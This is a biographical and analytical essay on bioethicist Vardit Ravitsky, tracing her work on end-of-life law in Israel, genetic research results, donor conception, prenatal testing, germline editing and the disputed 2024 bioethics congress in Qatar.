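# Vardit Ravitsky: a bioethicist's career from Montreal to the Hastings Center

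## Who is Vardit Ravitsky, and how did she come to bioethics?

Vardit Ravitsky is an Israeli-Canadian bioethicist who taught at the Université de Montréal from 2009 and has been president of The Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute in New York State, since September 2023. The US National Academy of Medicine elected her a member in October 2026. According to The Hastings Center's *Vardit Ravitsky Elected to the National Academy of Medicine*, the academy chose her for her work on reproductive technologies and rights, gene editing, mitochondrial replacement (using a donor egg's mitochondria so that a child does not inherit the mother's mitochondrial disease) and the use of AI in health.

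Ravitsky wrote her doctorate about altering the DNA of embryos years before anyone had a practical way to do it, and she was in mid-career when the tools became available. She is a philosopher who has worked mostly among people who write rules and fund research. In Genome Canada's *Eight Questions with GE3LS Researchers*, she says she has never held a post in a philosophy department and calls herself a bioethicist instead.

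Bioethics is the study of the moral questions that medicine, health policy and the life sciences raise. The American biochemist Van Rensselaer Potter coined the word around 1970 and used it broadly to include what people owe to the natural world, but for decades most of the field's work concerned patients and research subjects. Bioethicists sit on the boards that review experiments on people, advise hospitals on hard cases and help governments draft policy. They also do research. Ravitsky's team combines philosophical argument with policy comparisons, surveys and interviews.

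Many scientists encounter bioethics only when a board objects to their study, so they see bioethicists as "The Ethics Police", as Ravitsky put it in CSHL's *Humans of Banbury*, an interview from a December 2022 meeting on research in private spaceflight. She thinks the field exists to help science progress by keeping it responsible. But a review board that could never refuse a study would have little purpose, and she also says in the interview that bioethicists need the courage to give a clear answer when one answer is better than another.

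### From Paris to Bar-Ilan

Ravitsky grew up in a Modern Orthodox community in Jerusalem, surrounded by academic philosophers, and came to bioethics indirectly. After military service, she spent a year in Paris studying French language and literature, then a year in Tel Aviv studying film and philosophy, intending to become a film director, according to Sarner's (2021) Times of Israel profile, *Israeli-Canadian bioethicist*. She then returned to Paris for a BA in philosophy at the Sorbonne.

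In The Hastings Center's *Q & A with Vardit Ravitsky*, Ravitsky says she became interested in the field after a friend in fertility treatment asked her to donate an egg. She wanted to help but could not decide whether the child would in some sense be hers, and reading about that question led her to bioethics. She returns to the question of genetic ties throughout her later work on people conceived with donor eggs and sperm.

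She began a master's degree at the Hebrew University and finished one at the University of New Mexico. Sarner gives its subject as bioethics, but the Hastings Center's *Hastings Center Names Vardit Ravitsky New President* (2023) gives it as philosophy. That fits better with her own account of training in philosophy, during which a supervisor showed her what the discipline could do for medical questions. By then she had settled on the ethics of reproduction. Bar-Ilan University, near Tel Aviv, then offered her a scholarship for a doctorate. She taught bioethics there while writing her thesis and received the degree in 2004. She says she was the first graduate of Israel's first doctoral programme in bioethics, which was part of a philosophy department.

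In her thesis, *Genetic Intervention and the Shaping of Human Identity*, Ravitsky asked what ethical principles should guide people's choices if they could ever edit the DNA of embryos. She has since called this a science fiction question for its day, which is fair. Around 2000, laboratories could add genes to animal embryos, but the new DNA usually landed at random, and nobody had a practical method for changing a chosen stretch of a human embryo's genome. CRISPR, which made such targeted changes cheap, did not arrive until 2012.

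She had no existing practice to study, so she looked for a similar one. In *Genetics and Education*, a short paper from her doctoral years, Ravitsky (2002) proposed that schooling and genetic intervention both shape who a child becomes, and that philosophers of education had already worked through many of the disputes geneticists would face. These disputes typically set parents against the state. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, despite a state law requiring them to stay. Philosophers had usually argued over which side has the better claim to judge the child's interests. Ravitsky thought this framing left out the child's own right to a cultural identity, and that no account of a child's best interests in a diverse liberal society is complete without that right.

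The analogy is weak in one obvious way, because a grown child can at least partly reject an upbringing but can't reject an edited gene. Still, it gave her a way to reason about a technology that nobody had yet used, and her interest in culture carried over into her other work at the time.

### The ventilator and the timer

In 2000 Israel's Minister of Health set up a public committee to draft a law on the care of dying patients. Avraham Steinberg, a physician and rabbi, chaired the committee, whose 59 members were divided into medical, philosophical, legal and rabbinic groups. Ravitsky, still a doctoral student, was a member from 2000 to 2002. She did preparatory research and helped draft the proposal. The committee delivered it in January 2002, and the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed it in December 2005 as the Dying Patient Law. The law covers people whom doctors expect to die within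 six months.

The hardest question was what to do about ventilators. In most Western countries, courts and bioethicists see no moral difference between withholding a treatment the patient does not want and withdrawing it once it has begun. Jewish religious law, known as Halakha, has traditionally distinguished between the two. In *Timers on ventilators*, published in the BMJ while the bill was still pending, Ravitsky (2005) explained this distinction through an old image of the dying person as a flickering candle. One may let the candle burn down but may not put a finger on it, because the act of snuffing it out is wrong even when death at that moment would be an acceptable outcome.

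The committee's philosophers turned this into a legal distinction between two kinds of treatment. Discrete treatment, such as dialysis or blood transfusion, "begins and ends in well-defined cycles", so declining the next session counts only as withholding treatment. Continuous treatment, of which mechanical ventilation is the main example, has no clear break between cycles, so stopping it counts as withdrawing treatment. Under the bill, a patient could refuse a ventilator beforehand but could not ask a doctor to disconnect it afterwards.

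Ravitsky acknowledged that this would keep some patients on machines against their will. Others, fearing that, would refuse a ventilator that might have helped them and die sooner than necessary. Because the need for a ventilator often comes suddenly, families would have to make an irreversible choice in a hurry. Doctors might also hesitate to start treatment they could never stop.

The committee got around this by dividing the continuous treatment into separate cycles. A doctor sets a timer on the ventilator for a fixed period, such as a week, and the patient, the family and the staff use that time to talk. If they want to continue, someone resets the timer. Otherwise, the staff sedate the patient, nobody touches the machine, and it switches off at the set time. Legally, nobody has withdrawn treatment, because the next cycle never starts. Orthodox Jews have long used timers in a similar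 way to run electrical appliances on the Sabbath, when they may not turn them on or off by hand.

Ravitsky considered whether the timer was just a trick, and answered that it would be one only if it disguised a wrongful outcome. She read the objection in Halakha as applying to the procedure, not the outcome, and compared it to a court throwing out tainted evidence even though the conviction would have been just. In her view, nothing rules out the result if it can be reached by an acceptable procedure. Y. Michael Barilan, an Israeli physician and ethicist who criticized the bill, supports her main premise. He noted in *Is the clock ticking for terminally ill patients in Israel?* that the rabbis on the committee, like the secular ethicists, accepted that death can be good for some terminal patients, and objected only to direct and active steps that shorten life.

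Not all rabbinic authorities start from there. Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, whom *The Halakhic Heartbeat at the Edge of Life* (2026) cites, held in one ruling that doctors must use every available means to prolong life, even by moments. On that view a timer does not help, because letting it run out is also forbidden. Barilan pointed to a ruling by Rabbi Waldenberg that permits disconnecting the machine and suggests there may even be a duty to do so when the patient is suffering. Under that ruling the timer is unnecessary. The timer suits people whose views fall between these two. Ravitsky's defence holds up well for them, but it gives an outsider no reason to accept the distinction, and she did not really claim that it would. She was defending a compromise that people with different values could live with.

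Barilan (2015), in *Rethinking the withholding/withdrawing distinction*, challenged the distinction itself. He argued that whether stopping a ventilator counts as an act depends on how engineers happened to build it. When a nurse pumps air by hand, each squeeze of the bag is a separate decision, and stopping only means omitting the next one. Hospitals already move patients on ventilators powered by oxygen tanks, which someone has to keep replacing. Those machines are in effect discrete, yet the committee never discussed them, although it included clinicians. He thought lawmakers should not base the regulation of dying on a distinction that depends so much on an accident of design.

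Barilan also saw a practical danger. Manufacturers design ventilators so that they almost cannot stop by accident, but one with a timer stops unless someone remembers to keep it going. He and Ravitsky agree that it is harmful when patients cannot stop ventilation once it starts. He gives the example of a man with a degenerative disease who refuses ventilation because he could not later change his mind. Ravitsky would work around the moral objection to stopping ventilation, while Barilan would rather people no longer saw stopping it as a moral problem.

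Progress on the device has been slow. A hospital director proposed it to a rabbi as early as 1978, and the rabbi approved, but nobody built it. In March 2015, more than nine years after the law passed, Barilan reported that the ethics board of Hadassah Hospital in Jerusalem had only just approved a pilot study. The law did not settle the underlying question either. A joint commission of Israeli ethics bodies, drawing up rules for rationing intensive care during the Covid-19 pandemic, was willing to consider withholding further dialysis from patients with a poor chance of survival. The *Israeli Position Paper* on triage records that the commission's members split about evenly on disconnecting such patients from ventilators.

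### Genetic results and the way to Canada

Ravitsky had left Israel by the time the BMJ article appeared. She held a postdoctoral fellowship at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland, from 2003 to 2005, so she must have started it before Bar-Ilan awarded her doctorate. The colleagues she thanked in the article included Benjamin Wilfond, a paediatrician and bioethicist. She and Wilfond wrote the best-known paper of her early career, *Disclosing Individual Genetic Results to Research Participants*, which the American Journal of Bioethics published in 2006.

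People who give DNA to a study usually do so to help science, but the researchers may find something that matters to one of them. This problem was new in practice. In *Thresholds and Boundaries in the Disclosure of Individual Genetic Research Results*, a commentary on the paper, Dressler and Juengst (2006) explained that most studies until then had taken DNA on the understanding that nobody would hear about their own results. One reason was that a link between a gene and a disease that looks solid in the laboratory still needs population studies and clinical trials before doctors can rely on it.

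Ravitsky and Wilfond proposed that researchers judge each result separately and plan for this when they design the study. They gave the most weight to analytic validity, which is whether the laboratory has measured the gene correctly, and clinical utility, which is whether knowing the result can improve the participant's health. They argued that researchers should routinely offer results that do well on both, and should set a lower bar for utility than doctors do when deciding whether to order the same test. Researchers should next consider what the result would mean to the participant, even if medicine can do nothing with it. Last, they should consider the setting, meaning whether the team can explain the result properly, whether the participant could get it elsewhere, and how close their relationship is.

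Suppose a study of heart disease finds that a participant carries a variant that can cause sudden cardiac death, and a second laboratory confirms it. Drugs or an implanted defibrillator can lower the risk, so the researchers should offer the result. Suppose they also find a variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The measurement is just as reliable, but in 2006 doctors had no way to act on it. Some people would still want to know, to plan their lives. The researchers have a fair case for offering this result if they see participants every year and employ a genetic counsellor, but a much weaker one if they work from stored samples and have no counsellor.

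Ravitsky and Wilfond based the duty to disclose results on beneficence, respect, reciprocity and justice. One reply was that these principles do not bind researchers in the same way as doctors, who have taken on a duty to act for a particular patient. If studies give out results, participants may come to think of research as a kind of medical check-up, and recruiters will be tempted to oversell it. The objection has force, though mainly against disclosing findings that do not threaten life. Both sides would probably tell the heart patient. They would disagree about the Alzheimer's variant, where the framework leaves much to the judgement of researchers who may have no training for it.

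Others were also looking for a middle way. McEwen (2008) sorted opinion into disclosing almost nothing, disclosing almost everything, and balancing according to context in *Returning Results to Participants in Genetic Research Studies*, a presentation from the NIH's genome institute, where Ravitsky had been a fellow. McEwen found little guidance in law or regulation. Ravitsky and Wilfond's scheme takes the balancing approach. It has lasted reasonably well. Bogaert, Crevier and colleagues (2024) still listed it among the attempts to build a framework for these decisions in *Research participant perceptions of personal utility in disclosure of individual research results*.

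When the paper came out, Ravitsky was already at the University of Pennsylvania, whose medical school had hired her in 2005 as an assistant professor of medical ethics, her first academic post. From 2006 to 2008 she was a consultant to Genome Canada, which funds genomics research, and helped it develop a programme on what it calls GE3LS. The Hastings Center's *Vardit Ravitsky* spells this out as genomics and its ethical, economic, environmental, legal and social implications.

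In 2008 she became a senior policy adviser in the ethics office of the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the federal agency for health research. Sarner writes that Ravitsky started there while still at Pennsylvania, but the Centre on Values & Ethics' *Vardit Ravitsky* (2013) puts one job after the other, so the two may have overlapped. The work took her to Ottawa, and in 2009 she joined the Université de Montréal as an assistant professor of bioethics.

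## What did she argue about reproduction and genetics in Montreal?

Ravitsky worked in the School of Public Health at the Université de Montréal, becoming an associate professor in 2014 and a full professor in 2020. She spent much of her time there on technologies for having children or learning about a fetus. In her interview with Genome Canada, she calls the research her team's rather than her own because it mixes philosophy, surveys and policy analysis. The team also produced videos and online tools to help pregnant women decide about testing, which she had no training for and found "challenging and often scary".

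### The right to know a donor

Someone conceived with donated sperm or eggs may grow up without knowing it. Birth certificates do not mention donors, parents decide whether to tell their children, and many countries keep donors anonymous. In *The right to know one's genetic origins and cross-border medically assisted reproduction*, Ravitsky (2017) argued that donor-conceived people have a right to know their genetic origins, and that laws and clinics should change to respect that right. She had been writing about the subject since 2010.

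She divides donor-conceived people's right to information about their donors into medical, identity and relational parts, because people want the information for different reasons. To give someone a full family medical history, clinics have to keep the donor's records up to date. Someone trying to understand who they are may want to know what the donor was like. Someone who hopes to meet the donor needs a name, which British law guarantees. A country could provide the medical history and still keep donors anonymous.

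The medical part is the easiest to defend. Doctors use family history to choose preventive care, make diagnoses and advise people who are planning children. A woman who does not know that her parents used a sperm donor will tell her doctor about the illnesses of a man she is not related to, and the doctor will rely on that information.

The evidence on identity is weaker. Some psychologists describe a "genealogical bewilderment" in people who can't trace their origins, but Ravitsky concedes that research on such harm is scant and inconclusive. She relies on a 2012 review, which found that most donor-conceived people want information about their origins. The reviewers also warned of selection bias, and people who volunteer for these studies are probably those who care most.

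In *The Ethics of Anonymous Gamete Donation* (2014), the bioethicist Inmaculada de Melo-Martín disputed this part of the argument, denying that anonymity harms the interests the right is supposed to protect. She found no robust evidence for some of the alleged harms and thought the others too slight to justify a right. According to the news site BioEdge, she also rejected the claim that secrecy damages families and suggested that ending anonymity might itself cause social harm.

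Ravitsky replied in the same journal with *Autonomous Choice and the Right to Know One's Genetic Origins* (2014). As she restated the point in 2017, most people can decide for themselves how much their genetic ties matter to them, but a donor-conceived person without access to the facts cannot, because somebody else has already made the decision. That person has lost some autonomy even if the loss never causes distress.

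This is a better argument than the one from harm because it does not have to wait for the data. But it assumes that everyone else has the choice, which some critics doubt. Charles (2026), in *Arguments and Analogies*, discusses An Ravelingien and Guido Pennings, who pointed out that paternity is always uncertain. If the right is fundamental, they said, hospitals should test the paternity of every newborn. I. Glenn Cohen, a legal scholar who has written with Ravitsky, similarly proposed a national registry of people who have sex that could lead to conception. None of them wanted these policies. They expected readers to recoil, and then to ask why donor conception should be different.

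Charles answers that a moral right can exist even where enforcing it would do too much damage. Most people think adultery is wrong but would not make it a crime. Donor conception is closer to adoption, because a third party helps to create the family, usually for money, and governments routinely regulate markets. This seems right for clinics but, as Charles admits, does not settle what to do about informal donation between acquaintances.

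A more practical difficulty is that the right is useless to people who never learn that they were conceived with a donor's help. According to BioEdge, only about half of children conceived with donor eggs and a quarter of those conceived with donor sperm know this by the age of seven. One remedy is to mark birth certificates, but Ravitsky notes that many people see this as an invasion of privacy, and she prefers to counsel parents and encourage openness. Her approach therefore does least for people whose parents are most determined to keep the secret. She is more confident about the supply of donors, another common worry. Research at the time suggested that donor numbers fall when a country bans anonymity, but that clinics can restore them by changing how they recruit.

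Treatment abroad makes all of this harder. A child born in Britain may have a right to learn the donor's name at 18, but if the parents used a clinic in Israel, which required anonymity when Ravitsky wrote, the record is in a country that will not release it. Even where the law allows access, the child may have to travel far and deal with a clinic in another language. Countries also screen donors for different conditions, so a doctor may be wrong to assume that the local tests were done.

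### A blood test in early pregnancy

Non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT) uses fragments of DNA that pass from the placenta into the pregnant woman's blood. By about the ninth week, these fragments make up 10 to 15% of the loose DNA in her blood, enough for a laboratory to look for conditions such as Down syndrome, in which a person has a third copy of chromosome 21. Before NIPT, a woman with a worrying result from ordinary screening could get a firm answer only from an invasive test, usually amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle. The procedure carries a small risk of miscarriage.

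Lecture slides by Ravitsky (2025), *Current and Emerging prenatal testing technologies*, use Canadian figures to show how NIPT could prevent nearly all miscarriages from amniocentesis while finding almost as many cases of Down syndrome. Out of 450,000 pregnancies, 315,000 women had ordinary screening and 10,000 went on to amniocentesis. Doctors found 268 cases of Down syndrome, and 70 fetuses were lost. If women with a worrying screening result have NIPT before deciding whether to have amniocentesis, the number of amniocenteses drops to 300 and the losses to one, while doctors still find 265 cases.

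The ethical debate over non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT) began before companies started selling it in 2011. Schmitz, Netzer and Henn (2009), in *An offer you can't refuse?*, raised the problem of consent in Nature Reviews Genetics. Under the old system, a woman had time to talk to a counsellor between the screening and the invasive test, and the risk of that test gave her a reason to think. A single, safe blood test could remove that pause. Ravitsky replied in a letter to the journal a few months later, calling the new test "an ethical imperative" and arguing that its benefits to pregnant women were too great to justify a delay. Progress Educational Trust's *Reflections on the ethical debate surrounding non invasive prenatal genetic diagnosis* makes much the same case, accepting that the worries about consent are legitimate and arguing that the answer is to improve counselling while the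 test comes into use.

*Should early non invasive prenatal testing be opposed?* (2009), a blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, added that poor consent was already a problem. In a German survey it cites, 36% of women thought prenatal diagnosis was almost compulsory, and 16% had not consented or could not remember doing so. This is a fair reply to anyone who would block only NIPT, but it is also a reason to expect poor consent once the test became routine.

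In *Choice, not 'Reflex'* (2017), Ravitsky criticized a proposal for reflex testing, in which the clinic takes extra blood at the first prenatal screening and automatically sends it for non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT) if the chance of a genetic abnormality is above 1 in 800. The woman is told nothing until the second result is in. Supporters say this spares many women an anxious wait over a false alarm. Ravitsky replied that some women will receive information they never wanted, and that for Down syndrome the information will be nearly certain. She did not think better consent forms would solve the problem, because trained counsellors are scarce and clinicians who fear lawsuits present screening as the obvious choice. Women also often prefer to think of screening as looking after the baby rather than face what a bad result would mean.

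She set out the larger conflict in *The Shifting Landscape of Prenatal Testing* (2017). Since the 1970s, health systems have justified prenatal testing on grounds of both reproductive autonomy, a person's freedom to make informed decisions about having children, and public health, which aims to reduce the number of people born with certain conditions. These aims conflict when a well-informed woman declines the test or continues her pregnancy after a diagnosis, because the programme has respected her autonomy but failed to meet its public health goal. Ravitsky acknowledged that health systems have persistently fallen short on autonomy, but she still thought it crucial to resist the public health aim.

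Much of her reasoning comes from disability rights. Critics in that movement say that a programme that leads to many terminations sends people with the condition the message that their lives are not worth living. Ravitsky treats this as an objection to the state's purpose, not as a reason to withhold the test or blame women who end a pregnancy. She wants to make both choices realistic through legal and safe abortion, and through support and acceptance for families who raise a disabled child.

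James Toomey, then a law student at Harvard, criticized this in The Hastings Center's *Is Noninvasive Prenatal Genetic Testing Eugenic?*. He wrote that women do not end pregnancies at random. If ending one because of Down syndrome insults people who have it, he argued, then ending one because the mother is single insults everyone born to a single mother. He also compared screening to a cure. If a couple end an affected pregnancy and conceive again, the next child will have the same name and the same place in the family, and he thought one could see this as the same person without the condition. One reader replied that the second child is someone else, so nobody has been cured. Finally, Toomey argued that the disability critique also puts pressure on women, but in the other direction.

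That last point is a good argument against anyone who condemns the women's choices, but Ravitsky does not condemn them. His comparison with abortion also does little to weaken her position. Many people who support legal abortion would object if a government paid for it so that fewer children were born to poor mothers, and her objection to the public health aim is of the same kind.

Her position is harder to maintain when a government has to decide whether to pay for NIPT. Without public money, only people who can afford the test get it, but by funding it the state may seem to want to prevent certain births. Officials also want to know whether a programme saves money. Ravitsky objects to counting the care that disabled people would have needed as a saving, because this puts a price on their lives. She suggests presenting the test partly as a way to prepare for a birth. Her team's comparison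 of nine countries did not find that disability-rights objections grow as the test spreads. NIPT provoked strong reactions in the Netherlands and Britain, where its rollout was well advanced, but raised no disability-rights concerns in Israel or China, where public coverage was partial or absent.

### What Canadian women said

Ravitsky has co-led PEGASUS, a Canadian research project on non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT), since 2013. Between March 2015 and July 2016, the project surveyed 882 pregnant women, 395 partners and 184 health professionals. *The value of non-invasive prenatal testing* (Birko, Ravitsky and colleagues, 2019) reports the results. Asked to imagine being 40 and ten weeks pregnant, 78% of the women chose NIPT over ordinary screening. Two-thirds of the women thought it should be free for every pregnant woman, compared with 40% of the professionals. About 53% of the women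 would consider ending the pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, and 27% wanted to know in order to prepare for the birth.

The team published the answers about pressure in 2021. If clinics offered NIPT routinely, 64% of the women expected to feel no pressure to take it, but only 39% were unconcerned about more pressure to end a pregnancy affected by Down syndrome. Among the effects on society, the women worried most that people with Down syndrome and their families would get fewer resources, and least that there would be fewer people with Down syndrome.

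The 64% may be too optimistic. At the sites that kept count, fewer than half of the women approached filled in the questionnaire. Two-thirds of respondents had a university degree and more than a quarter worked in health care, so they were probably better able than most patients to refuse a doctor's suggestion. They were also predicting how they would feel. Another result supports Ravitsky's emphasis on counselling. When the imagined pregnancy was already at high risk, the 70 women who had learned about testing from a genetic counsellor were as likely to choose amniocentesis as NIPT. The others preferred NIPT by more than three to one. Women who see a counsellor may differ in other ways, but the gap is large.

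Ravitsky told Genome Canada that shortly after the project delivered its results, Quebec decided to pay for the test for some women on the team's recommendations. The timing is consistent with Birko and colleagues, who list Ontario, British Columbia and Yukon as the only places in Canada that were paying in 2018, so Quebec must have started later. Only Ravitsky's account supports the claim that the recommendations led to the decision. PEGASUS's findings on the test's accuracy and cost may also have influenced Quebec, as may the example of Ontario, which was already paying while the survey was under way.

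NIPT can now do more than it could when the survey began. In her 2025 slides, Ravitsky lists some single-gene disorders and small missing pieces of chromosomes among the things it can detect, and says that sequencing the whole fetal genome is technically possible. The risk of miscarriage used to limit invasive testing to serious conditions. She expects that without this limit, people will want, or be pressured to take, tests for milder conditions, diseases of later life or traits with no medical importance. She has called the prospect of children born with their whole genome already on record "intimidating".

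### Heritable changes and the word "serious"

Gene editing raises the same question of where to stop, but descendants inherit the result. Ravitsky had asked in her doctoral thesis what principles should govern it. After news broke in November 2018 that a Chinese scientist had produced the first babies with edited genomes, governments and scientific bodies had to take up the question. People willing to consider germline editing, which makes heritable changes to the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, usually said it should be used only for "serious" disease. In *The 'serious' factor in germline modification*, Kleiderman, Ravitsky and Knoppers (2019) pointed out that hardly anyone had defined the word.

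They considered two ways of doing so. On an objectivist view, disease is a failure of normal biological function, and experts can list serious conditions, as Britain's fertility regulator does for embryo testing. A list is clear, but it leaves out how people live with a condition and may stigmatize those who have one. On a constructivist view, what counts as disease depends partly on social values. This view takes in more of what matters to patients but is vague. Kleiderman and colleagues wanted to combine the two under international human rights law, which recognizes rights to health and to the benefits of science. Instead of a list, they proposed judging cases by criteria taken from embryo testing. These include how likely the gene is to cause the disease, when symptoms begin, whether treatment exists and what it costs, and whether the family could care for the child.

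Their example is phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder that causes severe intellectual disability unless the child starts a special diet early and keeps to it for life. The diet works, but it is expensive and burdensome, and some families can't get it. They ask whether safe embryo editing would be acceptable for this disorder, and say one could argue for a moral duty to pursue the basic research. They do not give a firm answer about use, and it is hard to see how their criteria could produce one, since they don't say how much each should count. If cost matters, the disorder is more serious in a country that does not pay for the diet. That may be true, but paying for the diet would be simpler than editing embryos.

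In *Is the "serious" factor in germline modification really relevant?*, De Miguel Beriain (2019) argued that the word "serious", which Kleiderman, Ravitsky and Knoppers were defining, should not matter. He saw no good reason to reserve editing for serious diseases once it is safe and effective, and argued that doing so would deny future people the highest standard of health. This turns their own appeal to human rights against them. They replied that the limit helps decide which uses are acceptable and which should come first. That is sensible for the early years, when the risks will be least certain and the benefit ought to be large. It is less clear why the limit should stay if the risks turn out to be small.

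Ravitsky has also argued that some existing bans are too broad. Mitochondria, which produce a cell's energy, carry 37 genes of their own, and faults in them can cause fatal disease. Mitochondrial replacement spares the child such a disease but keeps the mother's nuclear DNA, so the child is still genetically hers. In 2019 Ravitsky, Cohen and Eli Adashi argued in Nature Biotechnology that bans on germline editing deprive affected families of this help. *Human germline genome editing is illegal in Canada* quotes that country's law, for example, which makes it a crime to "alter the genome" of an embryo or cell so that descendants can inherit the alteration. The wording does not distinguish between editing a gene and replacing faulty mitochondria.

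Britain allowed the procedure in 2015. *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity* reports that the British government accepted that this was germline modification but denied that it was genetic modification. In 2016, a US expert committee decided that it was both. Like the Israeli ventilator timer, the British wording let lawmakers permit one practice while keeping their rule against a similar one.

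There are reasons to keep the bans. Nobody knows how an edit will affect later generations, and researchers have little experience of following a patient's descendants. Some people also object to altering the identity of a future person. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a 2018 review, found that most of the official statements it examined opposed heritable editing at that time. These reasons also apply to mitochondrial replacement, though less strongly, because doctors use healthy mitochondria that already exist and leave the nuclear DNA unchanged. A woman with mitochondrial disease can also avoid passing it on by using a donor egg, but she then has no genetic tie to her child, and people disagree about how much risk that tie is worth.

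Ravitsky thinks mitochondrial replacement raises ethical concerns. In 2016 the press reported the birth of a boy after an American doctor performed the procedure in Mexico for a Jordanian couple. The doctor said he chose Mexico because "there are no rules". Ravitsky argued that children born this way should be able to find out who supplied their mitochondria, at least until good long-term data exist. Even Britain, which had ended anonymity for egg and sperm donors, did not give them that right.

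## What has she done as a leader of bioethics institutions?

Ravitsky was still in Montreal when she became president of the International Association of Bioethics (IAB), which holds a World Congress of Bioethics every two years. She served from 2019 to 2022. When The Hastings Center announced her appointment in 2023, it credited her with creating an Award for Bioethics Service in the Face of Challenges, overhauling the association's networks and online presence, and promoting equity in the choice of congress hosts and participants. This praise comes from a new employer, and there are no figures to check it against. The point about hosts matters because the choice of one host started a two-year argument.

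### The congress in Qatar

In 2022 the association announced that its 2024 congress would be in Doha, Qatar, hosted by a centre for Islamic ethics at Hamad Bin Khalifa University. According to Medical Xpress' *Paper addresses ethics of bioethics conference in Qatar* (2023), the association's president made the announcement, and members elected Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, as president after Doha was chosen. Based on The Hastings Center's dates, Ravitsky was president when the announcement was made. The decision was the board's, and it is unclear how hard she pushed for it.

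The case for holding the congress in Doha was partly about fairness, since only four of the first 16 congresses had taken place in the Global South and none in an Arab country. Richie (2025), in *IAB 17th World Congress*, adds that the hosts could pay for scholarships and that people from the Middle East and Asia would have a shorter journey.

But Qatar outlaws homosexuality, restricts women's freedom to travel and has a long record of mistreating migrant workers. Rieke van der Graaf and four other Dutch bioethicists raised these points, along with corruption and the effect on the climate, in *The ethics of ethics conferences*, published in the journal Bioethics in March 2023. They asked the field to debate whether it was right to hold the congress there or to attend it. BioEdge reported that they also warned of "ethics washing", where an authoritarian government could use the event to look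 respectable.

Ravitsky, by then the association's vice president, replied with Jecker in the same journal. *The ethics of bioethics conferencing in Qatar* (Jecker and Ravitsky, 2023) argued that a government's human rights record should not shut its people out of academic life. Accepting only democracies as hosts would rule out nearly 39% of countries. The association instead asked each host to guarantee free debate at the venue. That August, they and three co-authors, one from the host university, proposed seven principles for choosing sites. They rejected a human rights test because "all countries would fail it".

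That may be true of a strict pass-or-fail test, but the critics' objection did not depend on one. Someone can believe that every country falls short and still think a bioethics congress should not be held where the police might arrest some of its members.

Appel (2023), in *Human Rights and Medical Conferences*, focused more on the government than on the delegates. He argued that authoritarian states host such events to gain legitimacy, which makes life harder for people who challenge them at home. He would allow exceptions, such as when local activists want the event or its subject is specific to the region. A meeting on protecting the Arabian oryx might reasonably be held in Qatar, but he saw little justification for holding a bioethics congress there. He would also boycott democracies that fail to give foreign delegates access, which is a good answer to the complaint that critics were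 singling out Qatar.

The decision put the Feminist Approaches to Bioethics network in a difficult position. It has met alongside the congress since 1996, but the association chose Doha without consulting it. Members voted to keep planning for Doha, according to the network's *Update on FAB Congress 2024 in Doha, Qatar* (2023). Some wanted to support women's rights activists from the region, while others feared for their safety. The hosts promised that LGBTQ+ delegates would be safe inside the conference area but, according to IJFAB Blog's *Organizers' Note*, could not promise the same for the rest of the city. In February 2024, Qatari police arrested a British-Mexican gay man, apparently after luring him through a dating app.

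The bioethicist David Magnus called the choice "a major mistake by the IAB board" in an editorial in Bioethics Today's *Qatar’s Bioethics Meeting and A Reply from IAB Organizers* (2024). He thought people travel to conferences mainly to build professional networks, so LGBTQ+ members who had to attend online would miss the main benefit. He contrasted the association with PRIM&R, a research ethics organization that moved a Salt Lake City meeting online because of local laws on abortion and LGBTQ+ people. He also denied that the host university was separate from the government. It is part of the state-sponsored Qatar Foundation, which he described as the government's main means of buying influence in academia, and he pointed out that tobacco companies had also paid for good science.

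Ravitsky was one of the 13 people who wrote the reply, *Bioethics’ Duty to Conference in Qatar* (Jecker, Savulescu et al., 2024). They conceded that no sharp line divides the Qatari state from the hosts, but noted that Georgetown, Cornell and Northwestern universities have ties to the same foundation. They thought the important question was how freely academics can speak, and saw no reason to doubt the hosts' assurances. They accepted that the choice would harm some marginalized people, and that the benefit to scholars in the region would not remedy that harm.

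On the same day, Ravitsky and four co-authors answered 15 other commentaries. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of International Bioethics Conferencing*, acknowledged that criticizing the government is a crime in Qatar, punishable by fines and prison, and that this put anyone who attended in person at risk. This is hard to reconcile with the confidence of the other reply, because a university can't suspend the criminal law, even if it promises free debate at a conference.

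They were more persuasive about the alternatives. The association had received few bids, and only Doha's guaranteed a free exchange of ideas. They also asked what their critics were doing for gay Qataris, who face the danger every day. The question is fair, but it is hard to see how a four-day academic meeting would make them safer.

The congress went ahead from 3 to 6 June 2024, in person and online. Richie counts 855 registrants for the congress and 62 for the feminist meeting, from 74 countries. That is a respectable turnout, but it doesn't show whether holding the congress in Qatar helped people there. The theme, "Religion, Culture and Global Bioethics", also drew criticism. *On Religious Influence in Bioethics*, published the following year, objects that speakers in some sessions treated religious values as authoritative without arguing for them.

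Ravitsky had long been willing to work with people whose values differed from hers, as she did on the Israeli committee on dying patients. The rabbis and philosophers on that committee worked out their compromise together, but the association chose Doha before asking the feminist network that would have to meet there.

### From choice to solidarity

The COVID-19 pandemic began during her presidency and made her much better known for public health than she had been for genetics. The Pierre Elliott Trudeau Foundation in Montreal named her a fellow in 2020, and she chaired its COVID-19 Impact Committee, a group of 12 Canadian scholars. According to the foundation's profile, she started a network that brought academic bioethicists together with ethicists working in Quebec's health system, and co-led a study of pregnancy and birth under distancing rules.

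In April 2021 the committee issued a four-page manifesto, *A Commitment to Action*. It called for "new structures, rooted in Canadian values" and based on solidarity, equity and compassion, among other things. The wording Sarner quotes is so broad that few politicians would object to it or know how to act on it. Ravitsky was more specific when he interviewed her. She said the pandemic had worsened existing neglect in care homes, prisons and Indigenous communities that had gone for years without running water. She called herself "semi-optimistic", expecting progress in elderly care and the justice system but not everywhere. The committee planned workshops with policymakers for the following year.

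In *Post-Covid Bioethics*, a Hastings Center essay from the pandemic, Ravitsky argued that bioethics had done an impressive job of protecting individuals from doctors and researchers but had been slower to deal with justice. The field concentrated on protecting individuals because it grew out of a reaction to the atrocities of the Second World War and abuses in medical research. The shortage of ventilators forced hospitals to think openly about who should get one, but health systems always ration care, often without admitting it. She wants bioethicists to bring those decisions into the open and ask whether they are fair. She also wants them to pay more attention to how income, family and culture affect health, and to what people owe to those in other countries.

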